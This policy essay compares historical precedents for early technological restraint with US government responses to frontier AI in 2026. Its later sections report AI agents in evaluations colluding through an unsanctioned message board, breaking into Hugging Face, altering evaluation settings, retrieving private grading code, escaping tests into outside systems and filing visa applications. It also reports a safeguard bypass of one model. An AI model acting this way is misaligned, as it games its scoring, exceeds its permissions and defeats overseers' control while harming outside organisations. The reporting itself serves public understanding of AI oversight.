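Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different species, is the usual example of restraint before any harm occurred. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours. A colleague worried that the new DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure this was safe, so he put further experiments on hold. In 1973 other researchers put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and several scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to step in.

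Berg and a small group published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to pause such research until they understood the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funds most medical research, issued the rules in July 1976.

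The NIH guidelines matched precautions to the type of experiment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. A second scale covered the bacteria themselves. At its middle level, researchers had to use strains so weakened that only about one in 100 million bacteria would survive outside the laboratory, and at the top level they had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

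Congress considered several bills but passed none. The guidelines had force because the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its money. Companies that took no NIH money followed them voluntarily. The NIH could also amend the guidelines, and it relaxed them within a few years as experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

Two years from the letter to the rules is very fast, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. There were few laboratories, one agency funded most of them, and the researchers would have been the first to fall ill. The organisers also limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons. The restraint therefore covered accidents by careful people but not deliberate misuse, and the Soviet Union was then starting a secret weapons programme that later used the same techniques. Companies pay for most frontier AI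 research themselves, so a government trying to repeat this approach would have less control through funding.

### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against soldiers was illegal. A few countries that wanted such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took part in the negotiations.

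Over the next few years, the ICRC held four meetings of experts, who studied what lasers do to the retina and how soldiers cope with sudden blindness. It held the third partly because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban, and the United States was the only delegation to oppose one outright.

Two weapons then made the danger harder to dismiss. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, and its leaflet advertised that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. The Pentagon reversed its policy on 1 September. On 13 October 1995, the United States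 "joined 43 other nations" in approving the ban, as Arkin (1995) reported in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The ban entered into force in July 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

The protocol bans countries that join it from using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but not from making them. Ten countries wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Armies also kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign against autonomous weapons, credits this narrow scope with bringing in many of the major military powers. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser before the conference ended, and Doswald-Beck found signs that Norinco had taken its product off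 the market.

Doswald-Beck calls the ban on blinding laser weapons the first time since 1868 that countries had prohibited a weapon before anyone used it on the battlefield. That may be slightly too strong. The ICRC itself told reporters about an American soldier who lost the sight in one eye to a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991, an incident that Ratnasabapathy (1995) described in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*. The law article *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) makes the more careful claim that the ban came before wide-scale deployment. The ban was still early, but countries took nine years to agree on it, even though few armies badly wanted the weapon.

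### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Congress held hearings that year, and a White House task force soon recommended restrictions. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, where they were easy to replace, but it put off dealing with refrigeration, which was more difficult.

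Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* uses this history to argue that governments can act without certain science or an alarmed public. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat was smaller than researchers had thought. In a poll taken shortly after the United States signed the ozone treaty, Americans ranked ozone loss fourteenth of 28 environmental problems. The article argues that it mattered more that companies could see a replacement for CFCs. DuPont made a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1980 it patented a way to manufacture the leading alternative. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that DuPont's chairman was still telling the Senate that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. In 1988, however, the head of the company's CFC division was talking about "a billion-pound market" for substitutes.

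The argument is convincing for spray cans. It is weaker for the binding worldwide cuts, because those followed a shock in 1985, when British scientists found that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers had fully established the cause. The treaty first required a freeze and partial cuts, and later amendments turned these into a phase-out. Every country eventually ratified it, and richer countries paid for a fund that helped poorer ones comply.

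The treaty came after some ozone had been lost, but before most of the damage that unregulated production would have caused. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, that world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

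The ozone layer is recovering slowly. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, announced in November that unusual weather had made the 2026 Antarctic hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals were still as high as in 2000. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should recover by about 2066 over Antarctica and about 2040 over most of the world, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

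### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1970s and 1980s often stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. People knew the date in advance but not how many systems would fail. The US government began work on the problem in 1995. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reported the government's estimate that the country had spent $100 billion on repairs, including about $8.5 billion by federal agencies, and that the rest of the world had spent another $100 billion. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion for the whole world.

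Regulators could give orders to banks and federal agencies, but most companies made the repairs to protect themselves. In 1998, Congress limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness, so that they would share what they had learned. The failures were small. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* lists late Medicare payments, double-billing by credit card companies, faults in some cities' emergency phone lines and a degraded spy satellite system.

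People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Senator Robert Bennett, who had led the Senate's committee on the problem, said that the results could have been catastrophic without them. Representative Stephen Horn argued in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that boards of directors would not have let companies waste hundreds of millions of dollars. The economist Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was unproductive or at least misdirected. Sceptics also note that countries such as Italy did much less and had few problems. A critic in BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* suggested that officials who claimed success were taking credit for preventing something that would not have happened anyway.

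Horn's argument is weaker than it looks, because directors can panic together and their lawyers were telling them what would happen if they did nothing and something broke. The comparison with Italy is better evidence, but countries that started late could use software that others had already paid to repair, and many of them depended less on computers. In his later essay *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin predicts that the question will never be settled. A reasonable guess is that some of the repairs were essential and that a cheaper policy of fixing the critical systems first would have prevented most of the harm.

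The Y2K computer repairs had unusual backers. Phillimore and Davison observe in *A precautionary tale* that the governments and corporations behind the repairs routinely opposed precaution about environmental dangers such as global warming. One likely reason for the difference is that a bank that repaired its computers kept the benefit, whereas a company that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors.

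### Early choices and the California report

People often cite the internet as a precedent for light regulation, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. The final version, from June 2025, neither supports nor opposes any particular bill.

The internet's first protocols served a small community of researchers who trusted one another. In the 1970s, security specialists were already writing about the weaknesses of computer systems, but the internet's basic design changed little. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, but the weaknesses remained. By the time businesses and the public had moved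 online, it was no longer practical to fix them in the basic design.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early choices about design and policy can last for decades, and that the opportunity to influence them is temporary. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma and has the same difficulty. The openness that made the internet insecure also made it easy to join and build on. If a government had insisted on strong security in 1980, the result might have been a safer network or a much smaller one.

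Bommasani and colleagues' other two main cases are tobacco and oil, where companies knew more about the risks than they admitted publicly. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, but American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, and it said only that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Federal law also overrode stronger state efforts. In the oil industry, a 1968 report for the companies' trade association warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these cases that governments should use companies' expertise and have outsiders verify what the companies say.

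They do not accuse AI developers of the same motives, and note that many have published safety frameworks. They also give three examples of regulation that worked without ruining an industry: seat belt laws, pesticide rules and building codes. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US federal government required belts in new cars from 1968. As late as 1984, 65% of Americans opposed laws that would make people wear them, but belts now save almost 9,000 American lives a year by an official estimate. However, a state can inspect buildings and cars within its own borders, but not an AI model that runs on computers abroad. A driver also gains personally from a seat belt, while an AI model can affect people who never use it.

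### What the early cases have in common

The table compares the main cases as they stood when governments were deciding what to do. The entries are rough judgements, and another reader of the same history might change several.

| Case | Number of actors | Cost of restraint | Ease of verification | Visibility of the danger | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs before 1962 | Many companies, one regulator in each country | Moderate: testing and delay | Easy, since the product is on sale | Low until patients were hurt | Often an older drug |
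| Atomic energy, 1946 | Two that mattered most | Very high | Hard without free inspection | Very high | None |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Few laboratories, one main funder | Low: a short pause | Fairly easy | Hypothetical | Weakened bacteria |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | 44 countries, few producers | Low | Hard for production | Low, but easy to imagine | Other weapons |
| CFCs, 1987 | Few producers, eventually all countries | Moderate and falling | Fairly easy | Measured from 1985 | In development |
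| Year 2000 repairs | Very many, each protecting itself | High in total | Easy for each owner | Known date, unknown size | Corrected software |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Few leading developers, mostly in two countries | Possibly very high | Hard for software, easier for large data centres | Mixed | Partial at best |

The number of actors only partly explains whether early action succeeded. Two governments could have settled the future of atomic weapons in 1946 but failed, while many companies fixed the Y2K bug without a treaty. The visibility of the danger wasn't decisive either. Control of atomic energy failed despite the most visible danger in the table, and scientists took early precautions with recombinant DNA before anyone had observed harm from it.

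Early restraint seems to depend more on how much people have to give up than on whether compliance can be verified. Where governments or scientists acted early, the people who had to hold back usually gave up little, kept the benefit themselves, or had something else to use. Verification matters when one side would lose badly if the other cheated. The problem of verifying compliance ruined the negotiations over atomic energy, but the countries that banned blinding lasers dropped the part that needed inspections.

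Frontier AI as a whole looks most like atomic energy. Developers and governments expect enormous economic and military gains from it, they have no substitute for its general ability, and a government cannot easily tell what a rival is training. Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, which inspectors may be able to count, as they did with uranium. But a thief can copy a finished model's weights, which is impossible with a bomb.

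But governments can also make narrower decisions about AI, and some of these resemble the cases that went well. A hospital that uses AI to find flaws in its own software is like a bank fixing its Y2K bugs in 1998, since it pays for the repair and keeps the benefit. A ban on one narrow use that few armies need would be similar to the protocol on blinding lasers. A rule that developers must show evidence of safety before release would work like the 1938 drug law. The FDA had an easier task, though, because AI systems can change after testing and can behave differently when they detect a test, while drugs cannot.

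AI leaves governments less time to act than any of these technologies did. The recombinant DNA rules took two years from Berg's letter, the laser protocol nine years from the first proposal, and the Montreal Protocol thirteen years from Molina and Rowland's paper. Bommasani and colleagues say society must settle its rules for AI in a fraction of the time it spent debating seat belts. The favourable cases show that governments can act before most of the harm occurs, but only the recombinant DNA effort, which scientists started, was fast enough to keep up with AI.

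### How much a few cases can prove

Six past cases cannot establish which of five features matters. Even if each feature could only be high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the six cases cover at most six of them. Cost and the availability of substitutes also tend to vary together, so the table can't separate their effects. Strong scientific leadership could explain the outcomes for recombinant DNA and ozone, but that explanation would have to account for why the atomic scientists who campaigned for international control in 1945 and 1946 failed.

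Bommasani and colleagues also chose cases where regulation could have changed the outcome, which is sensible for finding lessons but gives little evidence of how often such cases occur. Their accounts of the failures with tobacco, oil and the internet run to several pages, while the successes with pesticides, building codes and seat belts get a few paragraphs each. They explain that the accounts of successes are shorter because the lessons are simpler, not necessarily because successes are rarer. Successes also attract less study. California's building code limits stairs to 7.5 inches a step, and stair height causes so little trouble that hardly anyone studies it. A person who knows only the famous cases will probably think governments are worse at prevention than they are.

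The opposite error is to credit early action with preventing harm that would not have happened anyway. For ozone, scientists understand the chemistry well enough to calculate what would have happened without action, and the result is alarming. For recombinant DNA, later experiments showed that the danger had been small, so the restraint prevented little harm, even if it was reasonable when nobody knew. For the year 2000 computer problem, the only evidence is a comparison between countries that did more to prepare and countries that did less. Nobody can currently make a calculation for AI comparable to the one for ozone. If a government restricts a frontier model and nothing bad happens, critics will be able to say that the restriction was unnecessary, as they said of the year 2000 preparations.

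### When early restraint does damage

Genetically modified crops are made with the same technique that the Asilomar scientists paused. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. For years afterwards, European farmers grew only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain, although Europe kept importing large amounts of modified soya for animal feed. People elsewhere have eaten approved modified crops for decades, and there is no good evidence that these crops are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

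Critics of the restrictions most often cite golden rice, which contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists announced it in 2000. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and that about half of them die within a year of going blind. The Philippines approved commercial growing of the rice only in 2021, and a Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024. If the rice would have helped even a small share of these children, the delay did far more harm than eating the rice is known to cause.

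Regulation only partly explains the delay in getting golden rice to farmers. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be very useful, a better one came in 2005, and breeders later had trouble with yields. Health workers can also give children vitamin A capsules, which is cheaper than waiting for a new crop. Critics therefore probably blame regulators for too many deaths, though the true number is very unlikely to be zero.

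Regulators have a reason to make this kind of mistake, because the victims of a harmful approval are easier to identify than the victims of a delay. The children whom thalidomide injured appeared in newspapers around the world, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for keeping the drug out. Nobody can identify the children who would have kept their sight if officials had approved a crop five years earlier. Similarly, people remember the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but not the individual deaths from coal smoke that more reactors would have prevented. An AI regulator would probably feel the same pressure.

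The damage also depended on how hard the rules were to change. The NIH could revise its guidelines as evidence arrived, and did so within a few years. In Europe, each approval needed the support of national governments whose voters distrusted the technology, and new evidence of safety did little to change how those governments voted. The distrust came partly from the British outbreak of mad cow disease, when ministers assured the public that beef was safe before scientists linked it to a fatal brain disease in people. Berg later thought that the early caution over recombinant DNA might have helped the technology succeed, and the National Library of Medicine says it did much to calm public fears. By this account, the moratorium delayed research briefly and helped persuade the public to let it continue.

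## What has moved the US government to act on frontier AI?

Thalidomide and the Antarctic ozone hole led governments to adopt rules that specialists had already been proposing. John Kingdon explained this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), arguing that three things usually develop separately: the problems officials notice, the solutions specialists have ready, and the political mood. When all three line up, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and anyone who wants to use it needs a proposal already written.

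In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland called the shocks that open these windows focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. A shock is not always enough to change policy. Birkland found that earthquakes changed American policy more than hurricanes did, largely because engineers and earth scientists were organised and knew which reforms they wanted.

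An event also doesn't have to hurt anyone to prompt a government to act. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States had founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. A government can therefore act at three points: before anyone has shown a danger, after someone has demonstrated a dangerous capability, or after an incident. American measures on frontier AI between 2023 and 2026 include examples of each.

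### From the Biden order to Mythos

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and what their safety tests had found. Few if any models had been trained with that much computation, and none had been shown to be able to carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

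That May, the Commerce Department announced it would also rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which had put export controls on model weights. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department's reason was that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) later described the danger as models that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them with very little human help.

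Mythos had much the same effect as Sputnik. Officials could see what a hostile government might do with a similar model, even though Mythos had not caused a disaster. According to Leicht's essay *Locked Down*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because small banks were worried about their security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the company's work with the government on a response to about the third week of April. Officials could propose pre-release testing, which CAISI and its partners had already been doing on Anthropic's models for nearly two years. In Kingdon's terms, officials had a problem and a solution, but the politics were still unsettled.

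### The order Trump rejected and the order he signed

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. It cancelled the event after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

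On 2 June he signed a very similar order in private. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes from the draft. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a model before the developer shared it with other partners. The signed order reduced this to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also gave the Commerce Secretary a role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

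The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks that measure how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to covered models. The government and the developer would then choose together which trusted partners got the model next.

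The text rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval process, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI". A developer who declines to take part breaks no rule. The benchmarks deal only with hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not count as covered.

Lennett quotes critics on both sides. Senator Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, called the claim that it was voluntary a fiction and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain more control over AI. Within two weeks the government had taken a leading model off the market, but under a different law.

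### How the Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

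Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the discovery was. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that the method gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously enough. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June order. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

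Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. The company later tested the method on other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the letter contained no evidence that outsiders could weigh against it.

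Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Officials can send this notice, which they call an "is informed" letter, privately.

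Both grounds depend on whether a person who types a question into an AI model and reads the reply has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they have. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could argue that a rival might use millions of replies to train a copy, a technique called distillation. But its rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt ordinary compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from a compiled program to its source code.

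Mayer Brown adds that the department advised in three opinions from 2009 to 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over such access was still before Congress, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The regulation also concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

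The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In return, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

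### The request to OpenAI and the unpublished framework

While the block was in force, the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the government wanted a short list of trusted partners to have the model first and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied, although Altman wrote publicly that the process was not quite "optimal". The administration later approved a wider release.

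This is the clearest case of preemptive action in the sequence, because officials acted after seeing a preview of the model and before the public had it. No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but it had just watched the Commerce Department force a competitor to withdraw its best product, so it could not have seen the request as entirely optional.

Agencies finished the voluntary testing framework in August, roughly on the schedule the June order had set. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A hostile state could learn from a published benchmark which abilities the NSA worries about, or a developer could use it to keep a model just below the threshold. These reasons do not apply to the timetable, the rules for choosing trusted partners, or the steps a developer should take if it disagrees with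 a finding.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, before the framework was ready, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

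OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", fits the definition of a warning incident because the damage was limited but the same behaviour could be much worse with a more capable model or a more important target.

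The government's earlier measures would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The Commerce letter restricted who could use a model, the request to OpenAI restricted who could buy one, and the June order let the government examine a model before outside partners received it. In the break-in, the agents left their test environment while the developer was still evaluating them, and no malicious customer was involved.

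Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. This was the first reported legal action against the company by a government.

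### The White House accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, a two-page document on "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. As Mascellino describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

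1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

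The summer's incidents clearly influenced the accord's first item, which applies during training and mentions unintended hacking. That is an improvement on the June order. But the accord creates no legal duty and carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does state that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

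On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its first action followed another incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they did not announce a penalty.

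The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and it plans a system for companies to give early warning of incidents. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

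The accord had set no dates, so the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company should form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) notes that all of this is still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any of its models.

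### Foresight or reaction?

The table sorts the main federal measures by what came before them. Some of the labels are debatable, especially the one for the Commerce letter, because Anthropic denies that the Amazon report demonstrated a new danger.

| Measure | Date | What came before it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Rapid progress in chatbots | Before a demonstrated danger |
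| Trump's executive order | 2 June 2026 | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | After a demonstrated capability |
| Block on Mythos and Fable | 12 June 2026 | Amazon's report of a way around the safeguards | After a claimed capability |
| Request to stagger GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | A preview of the model for officials | After a demonstrated capability, before release |
| Testing framework | August 2026 | The June order | After a demonstrated capability |
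| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Hugging Face and similar incidents | After incidents |
| Demand to report rogue behaviour | October 2026 | Visa applications by a test model | After an incident |
| Deadlines for the accord | 3 December 2026 | The accord | After incidents |

A defender of the administration can argue that its June measures showed foresight. Officials began work within weeks of the Mythos announcement and had a policy in place in less than two months. They did not wait for criminals to use a similar model to shut down a bank. This was early compared with drug regulation, where Congress acted only after more than 100 deaths.

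The government arguably just reacted, since it prepared only for dangers it had already seen. Mythos was good at hacking, so the June order dealt with hacking. Models escaped from their tests over the summer, and under the September accord, companies were to prevent such escapes. The June benchmarks do not cover biological risks, which scientists had warned about for years. The administration had also discarded some earlier preparations. Biden's order would have given it regular reports from developers, and the rule on model weights might have given the Commerce Department a firmer legal basis than the one it improvised in June.

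The US government's action is better described as a reaction, but it was an early one, which is valuable. If a danger first appears as an ability that someone can demonstrate, a government that responds to demonstrations may still prevent the harm. But it depends on someone to provide the demonstration. Anthropic chose to announce what Mythos could do. A developer that kept such a model quiet, or did not test it for hacking, would not have created the opportunity for government action. Responding to demonstrations also gives no protection if the first clear sign of a danger is the harm itself.

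The shocks do not fully explain the decisions, either. The evidence about Mythos was much the same on 21 May, when Trump refused to sign the order, and on 2 June, when he signed a slightly weaker one. The politics changed in those twelve days, as Kingdon would have expected. It is also easy to credit a focusing event with a decision in hindsight, because something always happens before a government acts.

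The strength of the response also did not match the seriousness of the event. The harshest measure followed a disputed report about a safeguard, while a real break-in by hundreds of agents led to a voluntary pledge two months later. One possible reason is that export law gave officials a way to restrict foreign customers but no obvious way to regulate a company's own tests. Another is that relations with Anthropic were already bad, since the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

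In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says that little may change until more capable models frighten officials or injure someone, and that there may then be a sudden rush to strengthen CAISI.

### The case for improvised decisions

The main advantage of acting by letter is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, whereas a statute takes years and a formal rule usually takes months. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through the multi-agency review that licence applications do, and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A three-day response would have been valuable if the Amazon report had revealed a way for anyone to attack power stations.

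Improvised decisions are also easy to reverse. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and Lutnick relaxed them in stages as Anthropic made changes. A detailed rule written that June might have stayed in force long after the models it described were obsolete. Mayer Brown points out that after an emergency directive, the department can still write a narrower control once it knows which technical features matter.

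The threat of such a letter also gives the voluntary framework some force, even though the order that created it rules out licences. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The case against them

Acting quickly helps only if the government is right about the danger. If other models could already do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, removing it did not hinder attackers. The ban also cost defenders access to Mythos 5, which went offline too. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering their work, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost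 every new model, because no developer can make a safeguard that nobody will ever bypass.

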